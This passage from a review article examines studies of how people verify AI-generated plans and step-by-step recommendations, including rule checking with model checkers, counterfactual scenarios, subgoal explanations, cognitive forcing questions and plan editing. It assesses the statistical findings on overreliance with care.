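2. The language model extracts rules from her request and fits them to templates in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A happens before B" or "C never happens".
3. The user reads the rules in plain English, ticks the correct ones and asks for new versions of the others.
4. She sets a slider for each rule to say how strict it is.
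5. A model checker, a program that searches every state of a system for rule violations, tests the plan and lists any broken rules. The language model then revises the plan, with up to three attempts in all.

A plan that breaks a fully strict rule is invalid, but one that breaks a softer rule can still pass, with a warning to the user. However, the system selects rules at random for each check and is less likely to select softer ones, so a missing warning about a soft rule is only weak evidence that the plan obeys it. Four of the 12 participants said they did not understand what the percentages on the sliders did.

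In the study, each participant worked on two of three scenarios: scheduling a week, cooking several dishes for a dinner party, and moving members of a quarrelling family through a hospital. They used four versions of the system in random order and rated each on seven-point scales. Participants rated the full system higher than each reduced version, and the *p*-values below are for these comparisons.

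| Version | Perceived performance | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sliders | Not significant | 0.047 | Not significant |
| Without rule confirmation | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Language model alone | 0.0013 | 0.0257 | 0.0101 |

When participants could not confirm or correct the rules, five stopped after at most two attempts because the system had misread their requests and they couldn't fix the misreading. One said it would be more efficient to work out a solution themselves, since every plan would need double-checking anyway. When participants had only the language model, eight said it was hard to monitor errors and check plans by hand, and one admitted that they might have accepted a wrong answer if they had paid less attention.

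These ratings are opinions from a small group. Lee and colleagues did not report how many final plans were valid, or how many errors people caught with and without the model checker. The ratings suggest that people value being able to correct the rules, but they don't show that correcting them leads to better plans.

The hospital scenario also shows the limits of testing one plan at a time. A counsellor has to escort three people to another room, one at a time, and one of them can't be left alone with either of the others. In the paper's walk-through, the first few attempts fail, so the counsellor relaxes the hospital safety rule about escorting one person at a time. But the counsellor could have followed every rule by taking the difficult person first, going back for the second, returning with the difficult person, taking the third, and finally fetching the difficult person again. The language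 model had failed to find this plan, and the model checker could only flag the plans it received as bad. An analysis of conflicts, which covers all possible plans, would have shown that no rule needed to be relaxed.

### Whether the rules are right

When software checks the rules, the user no longer has to compare every step of the plan with every requirement, but she still has to decide whether the rules match what she means. Suppose the traveller asks to be home by Sunday evening, and the system turns this into a rule that her train must leave by Sunday evening. The software could apply this rule correctly and still accept a train that leaves at 18:00 and arrives at midnight.

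She might catch this error by reading the rule closely, but errors in the formal version are harder to see. One example in *VeriPlan* is a dinner party on Wednesday at 18:00. The published formula requires only that the party happen "at some point in the future", so a plan that moves it to Thursday would also satisfy it. The system translates its formulas back into English for the user to confirm, but the language model does this translation as well. If it produces the sentence the user expects, she will approve a rule that the software interprets differently.

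The language model has to translate the plan too, because the model checker can't read ordinary prose. If the language model drops a step or changes a time, the checker will test a different plan from the one people intend to follow.

Missing rules are another problem, because users can check that every rule on a list is correct without noticing that one is absent. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, as with the tea and the water, and an agent working alone may fill such gaps with its own assumptions. Five participants said that the list of rules helped them organise untidy requests and check that they had included everything. A user could also imagine a plan she would hate and check whether any rule forbids it. If she pictures a weekend with a concert at 22:00 and a train home at 22:30, she may notice that she never asked for time to get to the station.

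Confirming rules should take less effort than checking plans, because one set of rules can apply to many plans. *VeriPlan* restarts the translation with each new request, so users lose part of this advantage, and three participants asked for it to remember earlier rules.

### What would have to change

Once a user knows that her wishes conflict, she may ask what would make them compatible. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, propose answering with a counterfactual scenario, the smallest change to the problem that allows a plan with the property she wants. For the weekend trip, an extra €10 would let the traveller have the museum, the dinner and the concert, and an extra €40 would let her have everything. She can then decide whether to spend more or use the conflicts to choose what to give up within her budget.

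In their delivery example, a truck and its goods are at a depot, but the driver is at a coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot. No plan exists, so a contrastive explanation has nothing to compare. The deliveries would be possible if the driver started at the depot.

Gigante and colleagues distinguish two ways to change a planning problem to obtain a desired property. An existential scenario changes the problem so that at least one valid plan has the property, and a universal scenario changes it so that every valid plan does. For example, if a truck must return to the depot after its deliveries, adding this requirement to the goal ensures that every valid plan includes the return. A user who trusts the problem description then no longer has to check for it.

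The smallest change is not always the most realistic. The method counts altered facts, so adding a road counts as one change, while moving a driver counts as two because he is no longer at the old location and is now at the new one. Without further limits, the method could even place the driver in both locations at once, since that alters only one fact. Users or developers therefore have to specify which changes are plausible, and these rules, like any others, can be incomplete.

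In principle, the calculation is usually feasible wherever planning is. Gigante and colleagues studied changes to the starting situation, the goals and the preconditions of actions, each in both versions. In five of the six cases, deciding whether a change of limited size suffices is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as finding a plan. For the sixth, universal scenarios that change preconditions, they proved only a higher upper bound.

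The paper reports no test with people and leaves efficient algorithms to future work. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026), a survey of related methods, mentions no user tests either. It notes that most current methods can't compare different kinds of change, such as adding an action and altering a goal. The traveller would still have to decide for herself whether to spend another €10, look for a cheaper hotel or skip the museum.

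## What do users need when the AI recommends one action at a time?

A navigation app may announce only the next turn. The driver then cannot check a complete plan for impossible steps or unwanted trade-offs, and has to judge one action whose value depends on later ones.

### A good first step can look bad

Suppose a taxi driver can take either a passenger going to a suburb or one going to the railway station, and an AI system recommends which.

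| Destination | First fare | Chance of a second fare there | Second fare | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | €12 | 25% | €20 | €17 |
| Station | €8 | 80% | €25 | €28 |

The expected total is the first fare plus the average value of what follows. This is €12 + 0.25 × €20 = €17 for the suburb and €8 + 0.8 × €25 = €28 for the station, so the suburb has the higher first fare but the lower expected total.

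If the system recommends the station, the driver sees advice to earn €4 less on the first fare. Rejecting it would be underreliance and would cost her €11 on average. A system that accounted for only the first fare would recommend the suburb, and she would probably accept because the advice matches the prices she sees.

The station is the better choice only if the chance of a second fare there is above 36%. If a rail strike cuts that chance to 20%, the station trip is worth €13 and the suburb is the better choice. The driver may have heard about the strike on the radio even if the system has no data on it. But "take the €8 fare" gives her no reason to check the trains, so the recommendation needs to mention them, as in "take the €8 fare to meet the 18:10 train."

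### Naming the subgoal

Meeting the train is a subgoal, an intermediate result that several actions work towards. A 2022 paper, *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested whether naming the subgoal helps people judge a recommended action. The advice came from a conventional planning program that filled in sentence templates, so the results may not apply to reasons written by a language model.

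The 105 participants played a computer game in which a chef prepares several meals and has to deliver each one by a set time. It is hard to see the best order of actions because some can overlap, such as chopping a tomato while the salmon cooks, and the same tomato might be for any of several dishes. The advice came in three forms:

| Form of advice | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
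| Action only | Chop the tomato | Go to the station where ingredients are collected |
| Action and causal links | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger | Go there to move the tomato |
| Action and subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad | Go there to prepare the pasta |

The game blocked impossible actions, such as cooking a steak that was somewhere else in the kitchen, so players only had to check whether an action was the best one at that moment. This may be why causal links, which are most useful for checking whether an action is possible, helped so little.

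The researchers had 15 people play without advice and divided the other 90 equally among six groups. Each group received one of the three forms of advice, from an adviser that was either always right or right about 85% of the time. To produce wrong advice, the researchers replaced the best action with a random one needed for a later meal. Such an action is eventually useful, but doing it too early delays the meals due first. If a player ignored a suggestion, the planner made a new plan from the resulting situation. A player who rejects a single action therefore loses less than one who rejects a whole itinerary, because new advice follows at once.

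After a tutorial and a practice game, participants played two games with advice. They knew that some of it might be wrong, and they had to spot bad suggestions as well as deliver on time. With the less reliable adviser, people followed good advice about equally often in every form. Those who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games (p < 0.05 against each of the other forms). In that game, naming the subgoal reduced overreliance, with no sign of increased underreliance.

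This benefit probably depends on the type of error. The wrong action always belonged to a later meal, and the subgoal presumably named that meal, so a player could check it against the delivery times on the screen. A list of three possible dishes would have hidden the mistake. But naming the subgoal would not have exposed a wrong step for the right meal, such as slicing the fish for the sushi before putting the rice on to cook, because both steps are for the sushi.

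In the last game, everyone had to prepare three new meals without an adviser. Players who had previously seen subgoals lost the least time through late deliveries, whether or not their adviser had always been right. Both subgoal groups did significantly better than the group that had received only actions from the less reliable adviser. The paper also concludes that subgoals taught people more than causal links did, but the only significant differences it reports for this game are with that action-only group. With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences or exaggerated the ones it found.

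Another 20 people watched 25 short clips of the game and chose the form of advice that best helped them understand the chef's next action. They preferred subgoals to both alternatives. But every clip showed an optimal action, so their preference doesn't show that they would have noticed a bad one.

### Later experiments with other explanations

Four later studies tested other ways of explaining sequences of actions. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explained an AI's advice to taxi drivers about where to go next. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) showed people how a simulated car could have avoided a crash. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used images to explain why an agent had failed at a task. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared informative and empty reasons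 for chess moves.

| Study | People | Explanation and comparison | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleibaum and colleagues | 28 | Map of recommended moves, against maps of influential inputs | Average reward 98.2 against 90.2 (p = 0.080); choices 27% faster | Performance, speed and satisfaction |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 60 | Actions that would have prevented a crash, against only naming the action to change | 42.6% against 42.2% identified the right action | Diagnosis of new failures, and satisfaction |
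| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Images of what the agent expected, against no such images | 64.9% against 26.5% identified the cause | Diagnosis with the explanation in view, satisfaction and trust |
| Shymanski and colleagues | 108 | Informative reasons, against empty reasons or none | Test score 0.129 against 0.102 and 0.110 | Learning and satisfaction |

These four studies measured related abilities, such as earning more in a game or finding the cause of a past failure. Unlike the restaurant game, none of them measured responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

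The taxi game comes closest to the driver's problem. Participants moved around a city grid for 12 steps, each representing ten minutes, and earned points for dropping off passengers. The system predicted where people would want taxis and recommended a move. Its explanation consisted of a list of the inputs that most influenced the prediction, a map comparing demand with the number of available taxis, and an arrow in every square showing what the system would recommend there. A player could follow the arrows to see several moves ahead.

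Darker arrows marked places where the choice of move mattered more. The system calculated how much a choice mattered by subtracting the value of the worst action from the value of the best. For the driver choosing between the station and the suburb, this would be €28 − €17 = €11. A player with little time could therefore concentrate on the darkest arrows, although the values came from the same system whose advice the player was checking.

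Each participant played once with these explanations and once with five separate maps showing how much each type of input had influenced the advice. According to the abstract, the new explanations led to higher rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did choose significantly faster with the new explanations (p = 0.007), and they rated them higher on all seven questions about satisfaction. They may have chosen faster because one annotated map takes less time to read than five, or because they checked the advice less. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often participants followed the advice, but their published results don't include this figure or separate good recommendations from bad ones.

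### Explaining a failure

In one of the two studies of failure, the explanation more than doubled the share of correct answers, and in the other it made almost no difference. These results may not conflict, because the studies compared different things and tested people in different ways.

Gajcin and Dusparic's method searches for small, recent changes to a car's last few actions that would have avoided a crash, even if the other traffic had behaved slightly differently. It focuses on actions because telling someone what should have been different isn't always useful. For example, a car might have avoided a crash by being in the left lane, but this is no help if another vehicle was blocking that lane. In computer tests, the method found at least one sequence of actions that would have avoided the crash in 89% of cases, and these sequences worked in 85% of simulated variations on average.

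In the experiment with people, participants first studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations, and the researchers analysed nine of these. If the groups were equal in size, the published percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct identifications out of 270. When asked how to prevent the crash, the group that had seen the full explanations did slightly worse (17.0% against 18.5%), but the difference was not significant.

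In this study, the extra detail made people more confident but not more accurate, and they rated it as more useful and actionable. A user who feels better prepared might stop checking the AI's advice, or might reject good advice because of a mistaken theory about how the system works. Because both groups received explanations, the study can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

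Singh and colleagues instead showed people the situation that the agent had expected. Their method uses a world model, the part of an AI system that predicts how actions change its surroundings. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The researchers added a model that works in reverse, predicting the earlier state from the later state and the action. The explanation takes three steps:

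1. The user names the action that she thinks the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary model predicts where that action would have led.
3. The reverse model works backwards to a situation in which the agent would have chosen it.

Suppose the taxi system recommends the suburb and the driver asks why it didn't choose the station. This method might show her a station with a train due. She could infer that the system isn't predicting a train now and check the timetable.

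In the experiment, an agent tried to make coffee in a game world with unusual ingredients, such as lava. It failed in four videos because the researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of the 70 participants, each snapshot appeared beside an image of what the agent had expected.

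| What had changed | Correct with expected images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| A needed object was in a different place | 86% | 33% |
| A needed object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| An object the recipe didn't need was missing | 27% | 3% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants with the extra images also reported a lower workload and took no longer to answer. They could look for the difference between two images, whereas people in the crash study had to remember what they had learned and apply it to a new case. An explanation can help people while it is in view without teaching them to do the task unaided.

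The coffee task also suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained the agent in a world that never changed, so that a small alteration would make it fail and its expectations would be easy to predict. A better-trained agent might fail for reasons that images can't show. Participants also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, while a person who receives a recommendation has to find that out. Those who saw the extra images reported significantly more trust in the agent, although all four videos had shown it performing badly.

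### Useful reasons and real reasons

An explanation can also give a good argument for an action that the system chose in some other way. The chess experiment shows the difference between justifying an action and describing how the system chose it, although it tested how well people learned rather than whether they could catch bad advice.

Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. When they made a mistake in practice, a program recommended the best move. One group saw only the move. Another saw the move with an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third saw the move with an informative reason, such as that the pawn would attack the king and rook at once (a fork).

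Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle as 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving one in two moves and 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129. In the test, people who had read informative reasons scored significantly higher than those who had read empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than those who had read none. The researchers had excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, taking too long or containing too many mistakes. This removed people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some who tried and failed.

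During practice, the group that read the empty reasons had the highest average score, significantly above the group with no reasons. In the test, when the advice was no longer available, the average of the group that had read empty reasons fell by 21%, while the average of the group with informative reasons rose by 2%. Practice scores alone would have made the empty reasons look helpful.

Satisfaction ratings didn't show it either, because they didn't differ significantly among the three groups. In the crash study, by contrast, people rated the more detailed explanations as more useful but learned no more from them. Satisfaction, like trust, is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

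The researchers wrote the chess explanations themselves. Chess programs usually choose a move by comparing many positions that could follow, so "it forks the king and rook" may be true and useful without describing how the program found the move. A language model can write the same kind of sentence about a move that it or another program chose, and the sentence may read just as well if the move is bad.

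Fok and Weld's point that this matters less for a single decision applies here if the player can test the recommended move on the board. She has to check the opponent's reply as well as the fork, because the AI's reason can be true and the move still bad. For example, the pawn may fork two pieces, but the move fails if the opponent can simply capture the pawn.

Giving the system's real reason matters more when the user has information that the system lacks. Suppose the taxi system recommends the station because a nearby concert is about to end, but its explanation mentions the 18:10 train instead. The driver knows about the rail strike, so she rejects the advice. She has checked the stated reason correctly but made the wrong decision, because her passengers would have come from the concert.

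### Exact instructions or general guidance

A system can also tell the user exactly what to do or give her a rule for working out the action herself. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's *Precise or Broad?* compared these two kinds of advice in a game about driving an electric car along a motorway. One percentage point of charge lasts for one minute of driving. Stopping takes 30 minutes before any charging begins, charging slows down as the battery fills, and running out of charge adds 300 minutes.

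This task is difficult in the same way as choosing a taxi fare. Suppose the battery is empty and each of the next two stretches uses 20 points of charge. By the game's formula, charging for both stretches in one stop takes about 91 minutes. Charging for only the first takes about 51 minutes, which looks better, but the driver then needs a second stop, for a total of about 102 minutes. If each stretch uses 40 points, two stops are faster, at about 182 minutes against 208 for one.

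Some participants received exact advice, such as "Exit at this stop and charge 60%". Others received general guidance, such as "Charge enough to cover this segment and the next". Both came from the same calculation of the best strategy. People with general guidance had to add up the distances themselves and allow for uncertain traffic delays.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri first set out a mathematical model of what people would learn. After the advice stops, the chance of choosing the best action is

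*e*₂[λ + (1 − δ)²α + (1 − δ)β*e*₁]

Here *e*₁ is the person's effort while the advice was available, and *e*₂ is their effort afterwards. λ measures how much present effort helps by itself, and δ measures how different the new task is from the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact advice has a higher α because people can follow it with little effort. General guidance has a higher β because effort adds more to what they understand. As the tasks become less alike, (1 − δ)² shrinks faster than (1 − δ), so a remembered action loses its value sooner than an understood rule.

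The model predicts that general guidance helps only if the task changes by a moderate amount. With the paper's illustrative settings, people with general guidance are 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose the best action while they have advice, and 3 points less likely if the same task continues without it. They are about 3 points more likely to choose it after a moderate change (δ = 0.5), and there is no difference when the new task is completely different.

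In the first experiment, 90 people played two rounds without advice, three with it and two more without it. The researchers scored each round from 0 for the worst possible time to 1 for the best. In the last round with advice, under the harder traffic conditions, people with exact advice averaged 0.95 and those with general guidance averaged 0.65. The exact group mostly followed the recommended strategy closely, while the general group's choices varied much more and many of its members charged too much.

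The exact group still did better when the advice stopped and the route stayed the same. On a longer route, the general group averaged higher than the exact group under both traffic conditions (0.74 against 0.67, and 0.70 against 0.62), but neither difference was close to significant. Among people whose strategy had been nearly optimal with advice, 76% of the general group kept such a strategy afterwards, compared with 55% of the exact group. This comparison unfairly favours general guidance, because anyone could reach a nearly optimal strategy by copying exact numbers, while people with general guidance had to work the numbers out. Those who managed to do so were probably better at the task to begin with.

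The second experiment had 400 participants and added an intermediate form of advice, which told people to charge enough for the coming stretches "assuming worst-case traffic". After the advice stopped, half the participants continued on a familiar route, with different traffic forecasts in the last round. The others switched to a longer route they had not seen before.

| Round | Exact advice | General guidance with worst-case traffic | General guidance |
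|---|---|---|---|
| Last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Familiar route with new traffic forecasts, no advice | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| New, longer route, no advice | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The middle row covers only participants whose advice had come without a written reason. Among them, general guidance did significantly better than exact advice (p = 0.015), but the intermediate form did not. Mentioning the worst case didn't help, which is surprising because planning for the worst traffic was part of the best strategy. The new route produced no difference between the groups, as the model predicts for a large change, but it is hard to say in advance whether a real change of task is moderate or large.

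All the advice in these experiments followed the best strategy, so complying with it was never overreliance. The results show how much people can do once the advice is gone. What they learned could also help them recognise a bad recommendation, but the experiments didn't test this. The car-charging task shows how an exact instruction and its purpose could work together. Suppose the advice is to charge 50% to cover the next two stretches, which take 25 and 20 minutes with possible delays of 10 and 5. The driver can add these up, find that she may need 60%, and reject the number while keeping the plan to charge for both stretches. She couldn't do this if the advice were only "charge 50%", because she wouldn't know which stretches to include.

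## Do people find the errors in a plan before it is carried out?

People often miss errors in plans written by language models, even errors they could find by comparing the plan with their own request. When people can edit the plans, they fix some flawed ones but also make some good ones worse. Other errors appear only when someone carries out the plan, so reading it more carefully would not reveal them.

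### Errors that conflict with the request

The easiest errors to check are those that break a requirement the user has already written down. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in recommendations for everyday tasks, including an overnight trip to New York and the installation of a smart lock. Each of their 180 online participants worked on three tasks. Every task had three parts with one firm requirement each. The parts of the New York trip, for example, were the hotel, the lunch and the afternoon. For each task, an AI assistant gave a reply of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. Language models had written the paragraphs in advance. Each participant saw one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

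In the New York task, the room had to cost less than $360 with mandatory fees. A faulty reply recommended a room at $339 and mentioned a mandatory fee of $45, so the reader only had to add the two figures to find that the total was $384. Other errors needed no arithmetic, such as recommending a restaurant that started serving at 13:45 when the user wanted lunch at around 12:30. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the reply.

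Half of the participants received the replies immediately. They accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged and named the error in 38%. In the other 23%, they asked for a change or more information without naming the error. They had instructions to compare each reply with the requirements, with no mention of errors. This task is closer to ordinary use than the Gripper experiment, in which participants had to say whether each plan was correct.

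People didn't always act on the errors they noticed. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where participants said yes, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have decided the error didn't matter, since nobody was really going to stay at the hotel, and others may have misremembered.

In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error, which was a statement that contradicted the reply's own source. The main study therefore left out factual errors. Participants had to open the source to find the factual error. The pilot numbers are too small to establish a difference between the two kinds of error, but the pattern fits the maze experiments, in which people checked less when checking took more effort. In the main study, participants who received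 replies immediately opened the source for 46% of those replies.

### When the assistant asks questions first

The other half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before each reply. Each question was about a preference in one part of the task, such as whether the user wanted to install the lock herself or have someone fit it. The reply followed her answers but could still break the requirement for that part. For example, if she chose to install the lock herself, the plan might use a mounting bracket that took two weeks to arrive, although the lock had to be in place within one week.

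| | No questions | Error in a part the assistant asked about | Error in the part it did not ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later reported noticing it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

Among people who answered the assistant's questions, the location of the error made a significant difference to every measure in the table except whether they later reported noticing it. When the error was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they named it about as often as people who had answered no questions. They missed more errors overall than that group, and almost all of the additional misses were in the parts they had discussed.

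Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about part of a task makes that part feel settled. A user who has said how she wants to install the lock may feel that the installation, including its deadline, is taken care of. But the paragraphs on these parts also matched the user's stated preference, while the remaining paragraph followed a randomly chosen option. People may just have been less critical of a paragraph that suited them, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

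Participants who answered questions spent less time on the reply (an average of 55 seconds compared with 81) and less time deciding what to change (60 seconds compared with 81). They opened sources for 37% of replies, which was not significantly different from the other participants. The researchers did not record which paragraph people were reading, so it is unclear whether participants skipped the parts they had discussed or read them and missed the error.

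The questions had benefits too. Participants who answered them accepted 76% of the correct replies unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. Both groups accepted correct replies more often than faulty ones, by 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. The questions made people more likely to accept both kinds of reply but, by this measure, no worse at telling them apart. Accepting more replies saves time when the assistant is right, but lets more errors through when it is wrong.

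Trust ratings again did not reflect the change, as they did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the replies (5.1 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale).

### Questions about the plan

An interface can also question users after they have seen the plan. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds with 214 people who reviewed AI help with five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and restructuring the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw. One contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The drafts had the same flaws, so participants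 could also have found them there.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked a step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- The what-if group (50 people) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
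- The combined group (59 people) answered both kinds of question.
- The control group (60 people) clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback as overreliance if it accepted a flawed plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. These comparisons show only that the assumptions question did better than the what-if question, although according to the abstract it "most effectively reduced overreliance".

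A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reverses the ranking of the four groups. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the combined, control and what-if groups. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group comes last, with significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The results for the tasks are also reversed, so that people appear more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two rankings as consistent. The statistical model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback, which would explain the reversals and mean that the adjusted analysis also supports the assumptions question. If it was predicting accurate feedback, the question made people's feedback less accurate.

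Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). People found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it overrelied more than the assumptions group did.

The assumptions group changed their readiness ratings most often. The difference from the control group was significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjustment for individual differences and tasks. A changed rating is also weak evidence of better checking, because changes in either direction counted, whether or not the plan was flawed.

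A what-if question might help less because the reviewer takes the steps of the plan as given, and a reviewer who has to pick the most critical step is unlikely to choose an irrelevant one. With the €325 business trip, "What if the late train were cancelled?" would make the traveller think about other trains, while "What are you assuming by taking the late train?" could lead her to the hotel's closing time. Neither question points directly to a missing step, because both ask about a step already in the plan.

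The two questions also differed in how specific they were. GPT-4o wrote the possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if questions came from a template. The assumptions group may have done better because their question contained more detail about the plan, not because thinking about assumptions is a better way to check it.

### Editing plans and supervising agents

If the interface allows it, reviewers can change a plan as well as comment on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared control over the plan with control over its execution. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks. Pilot participants had rated the two financial tasks and the TV repair as riskier than setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

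The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Another could supervise the execution, by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table shows how often each task ended with the correct result.

| Task | Main problem | No control | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
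|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two actions in one step of the plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Plan lacks a search for the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Plan has a final step the agent can't carry out | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Agent picks the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
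| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped with the currency exchange. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one main step. But the agent could take only one action per main step, as a tutorial had explained, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The solution was to split the step in two. Most people who could edit the plan did not do so, although 104 of the 121 changed at least one plan during the study.

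Editing made good plans worse. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5, and the plans for the alarms, flights and trip to Japan all scored 5 before editing but averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterward. In the alarms task, the worse plans also led to significantly fewer correct results. Participants made 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have deleted information that the agent needed.

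Whether to let people edit therefore depends on how often plans are flawed. Averaged across the groups, editing raised the share of correct results by about 11 percentage points for the currency exchange and lowered it by about 14 points for the alarms. If every plan were like one of these two, editing would improve results overall only when more than half of the plans had a flaw like the one in the currency plan. This calculation is rough because it uses the only two tasks in which editing significantly changed the results.

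Some edits may also have been more sensible than their scores suggest. In the flight task, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks for flights tomorrow. The researchers counted a plan with flights tomorrow as correct. Unless tomorrow was that Wednesday, a careful reviewer might have questioned the date. A score based on the written request can't measure whether a plan serves the user's goal.

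Controlling the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan said to show the user several itineraries and let her choose, but the agent tended to choose one itself that didn't match her request. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. Participants who controlled the execution could correct the agent's choice, and they got the right result significantly more often, although they still got it wrong more than three quarters of the time. Controlling the execution didn't consistently help in the other tasks. Both kinds of control increased some aspects of workload, and each made people less confident at the stage they controlled.

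### Whether trust followed the quality of the plan

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, 79% to 97% of participants trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. Across the whole study, trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality (r = 0.056).

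The paper reports a much stronger relation (r = 0.723) between plan quality and "calibrated trust", which means trusting good plans and distrusting flawed ones. This is mostly a result of how calibrated trust is measured. A person who trusts every plan without reading it always has calibrated trust when the plan is good and never when it is flawed. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve calibrated trust in any task, and significantly reduced it in the alarm task.

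Another problem with the measure is that it compares trust with the quality of the plan, although the question was about the outcome. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as misplaced because the plan was flawed, even though the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The plan for Japan counted as correct, so they treated trust in it as good judgement, although it led to the right result only 6% of the time without intervention.

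The success rates are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and the rule of one action per step was specific to this agent. The finding about trust will probably hold for longer, because the flawed plans were neatly organised and seemed to cover most of what the user wanted, as newer models' plans do. One participant wrote that they had mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

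### Plans that look better than they work

People who can't recognise a flawed plan by itself might still be able to pick the better of two. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 questions, which were maths problems or trivia questions that required several facts. Four language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3 405B, wrote two plans for each question. The plans described what to find out at each step without giving any answers.

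Participants first chose which of two plans they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. The researchers recorded whether participants' first answers were right and how long they took, then combined these results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a task from the skill of the people who attempt it. The plan that made the question easier counted as more helpful.

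In 129 of the 300 pairs (43%), most people preferred the less helpful plan. With ties counted as half, their preferences matched the more helpful plan 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was only slightly better, predicting the more helpful plan 59% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia. People also didn't know which plan worked better for them personally, since they generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

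The test may understate people's ability to recognise useful plans. The 4,388 attempts amount to only about seven per plan, so the method must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful plan, which would push the results towards 50%. Participants also judged the plans without having tried them, and they had little reason to think hard because their choice didn't affect which plan they received. Even so, people who were good at recognising useful plans should have scored well above 56%.

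People preferred shorter plans for both trivia and maths, and for trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Features like these explained about 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Short plans were still more helpful for trivia, but not for maths.

Balepur and colleagues describe several pairs in which the preferred plan was less helpful. One question was about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan that used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search engine returned a page about a competition called Super Smash. The other plan used two simpler searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. A reader could not have known this without trying the search or knowing how the search engine would respond.

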